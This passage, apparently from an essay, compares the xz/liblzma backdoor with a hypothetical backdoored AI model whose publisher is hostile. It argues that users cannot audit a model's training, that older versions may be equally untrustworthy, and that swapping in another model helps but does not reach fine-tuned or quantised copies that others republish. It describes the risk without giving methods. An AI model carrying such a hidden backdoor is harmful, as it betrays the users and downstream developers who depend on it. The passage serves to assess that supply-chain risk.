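Recovery would be harder, because users of a backdoored model could not review its training the way Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits. They could go back to an older model, but if the publisher was hostile, they would have little reason to trust it either.

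Users of published weights might be better off than Linux users were in one respect. Much of a Linux system depends on liblzma, while many applications can switch to another company's model with modest changes, though the new model may answer differently and need fresh testing. Hartman's proposal for Debian favoured software that lets its users switch in this way. Switching would not deal with every copy, however, because other people quantise popular models, fine-tune them and publish the results under new names, and the original publisher cannot recall those versions.
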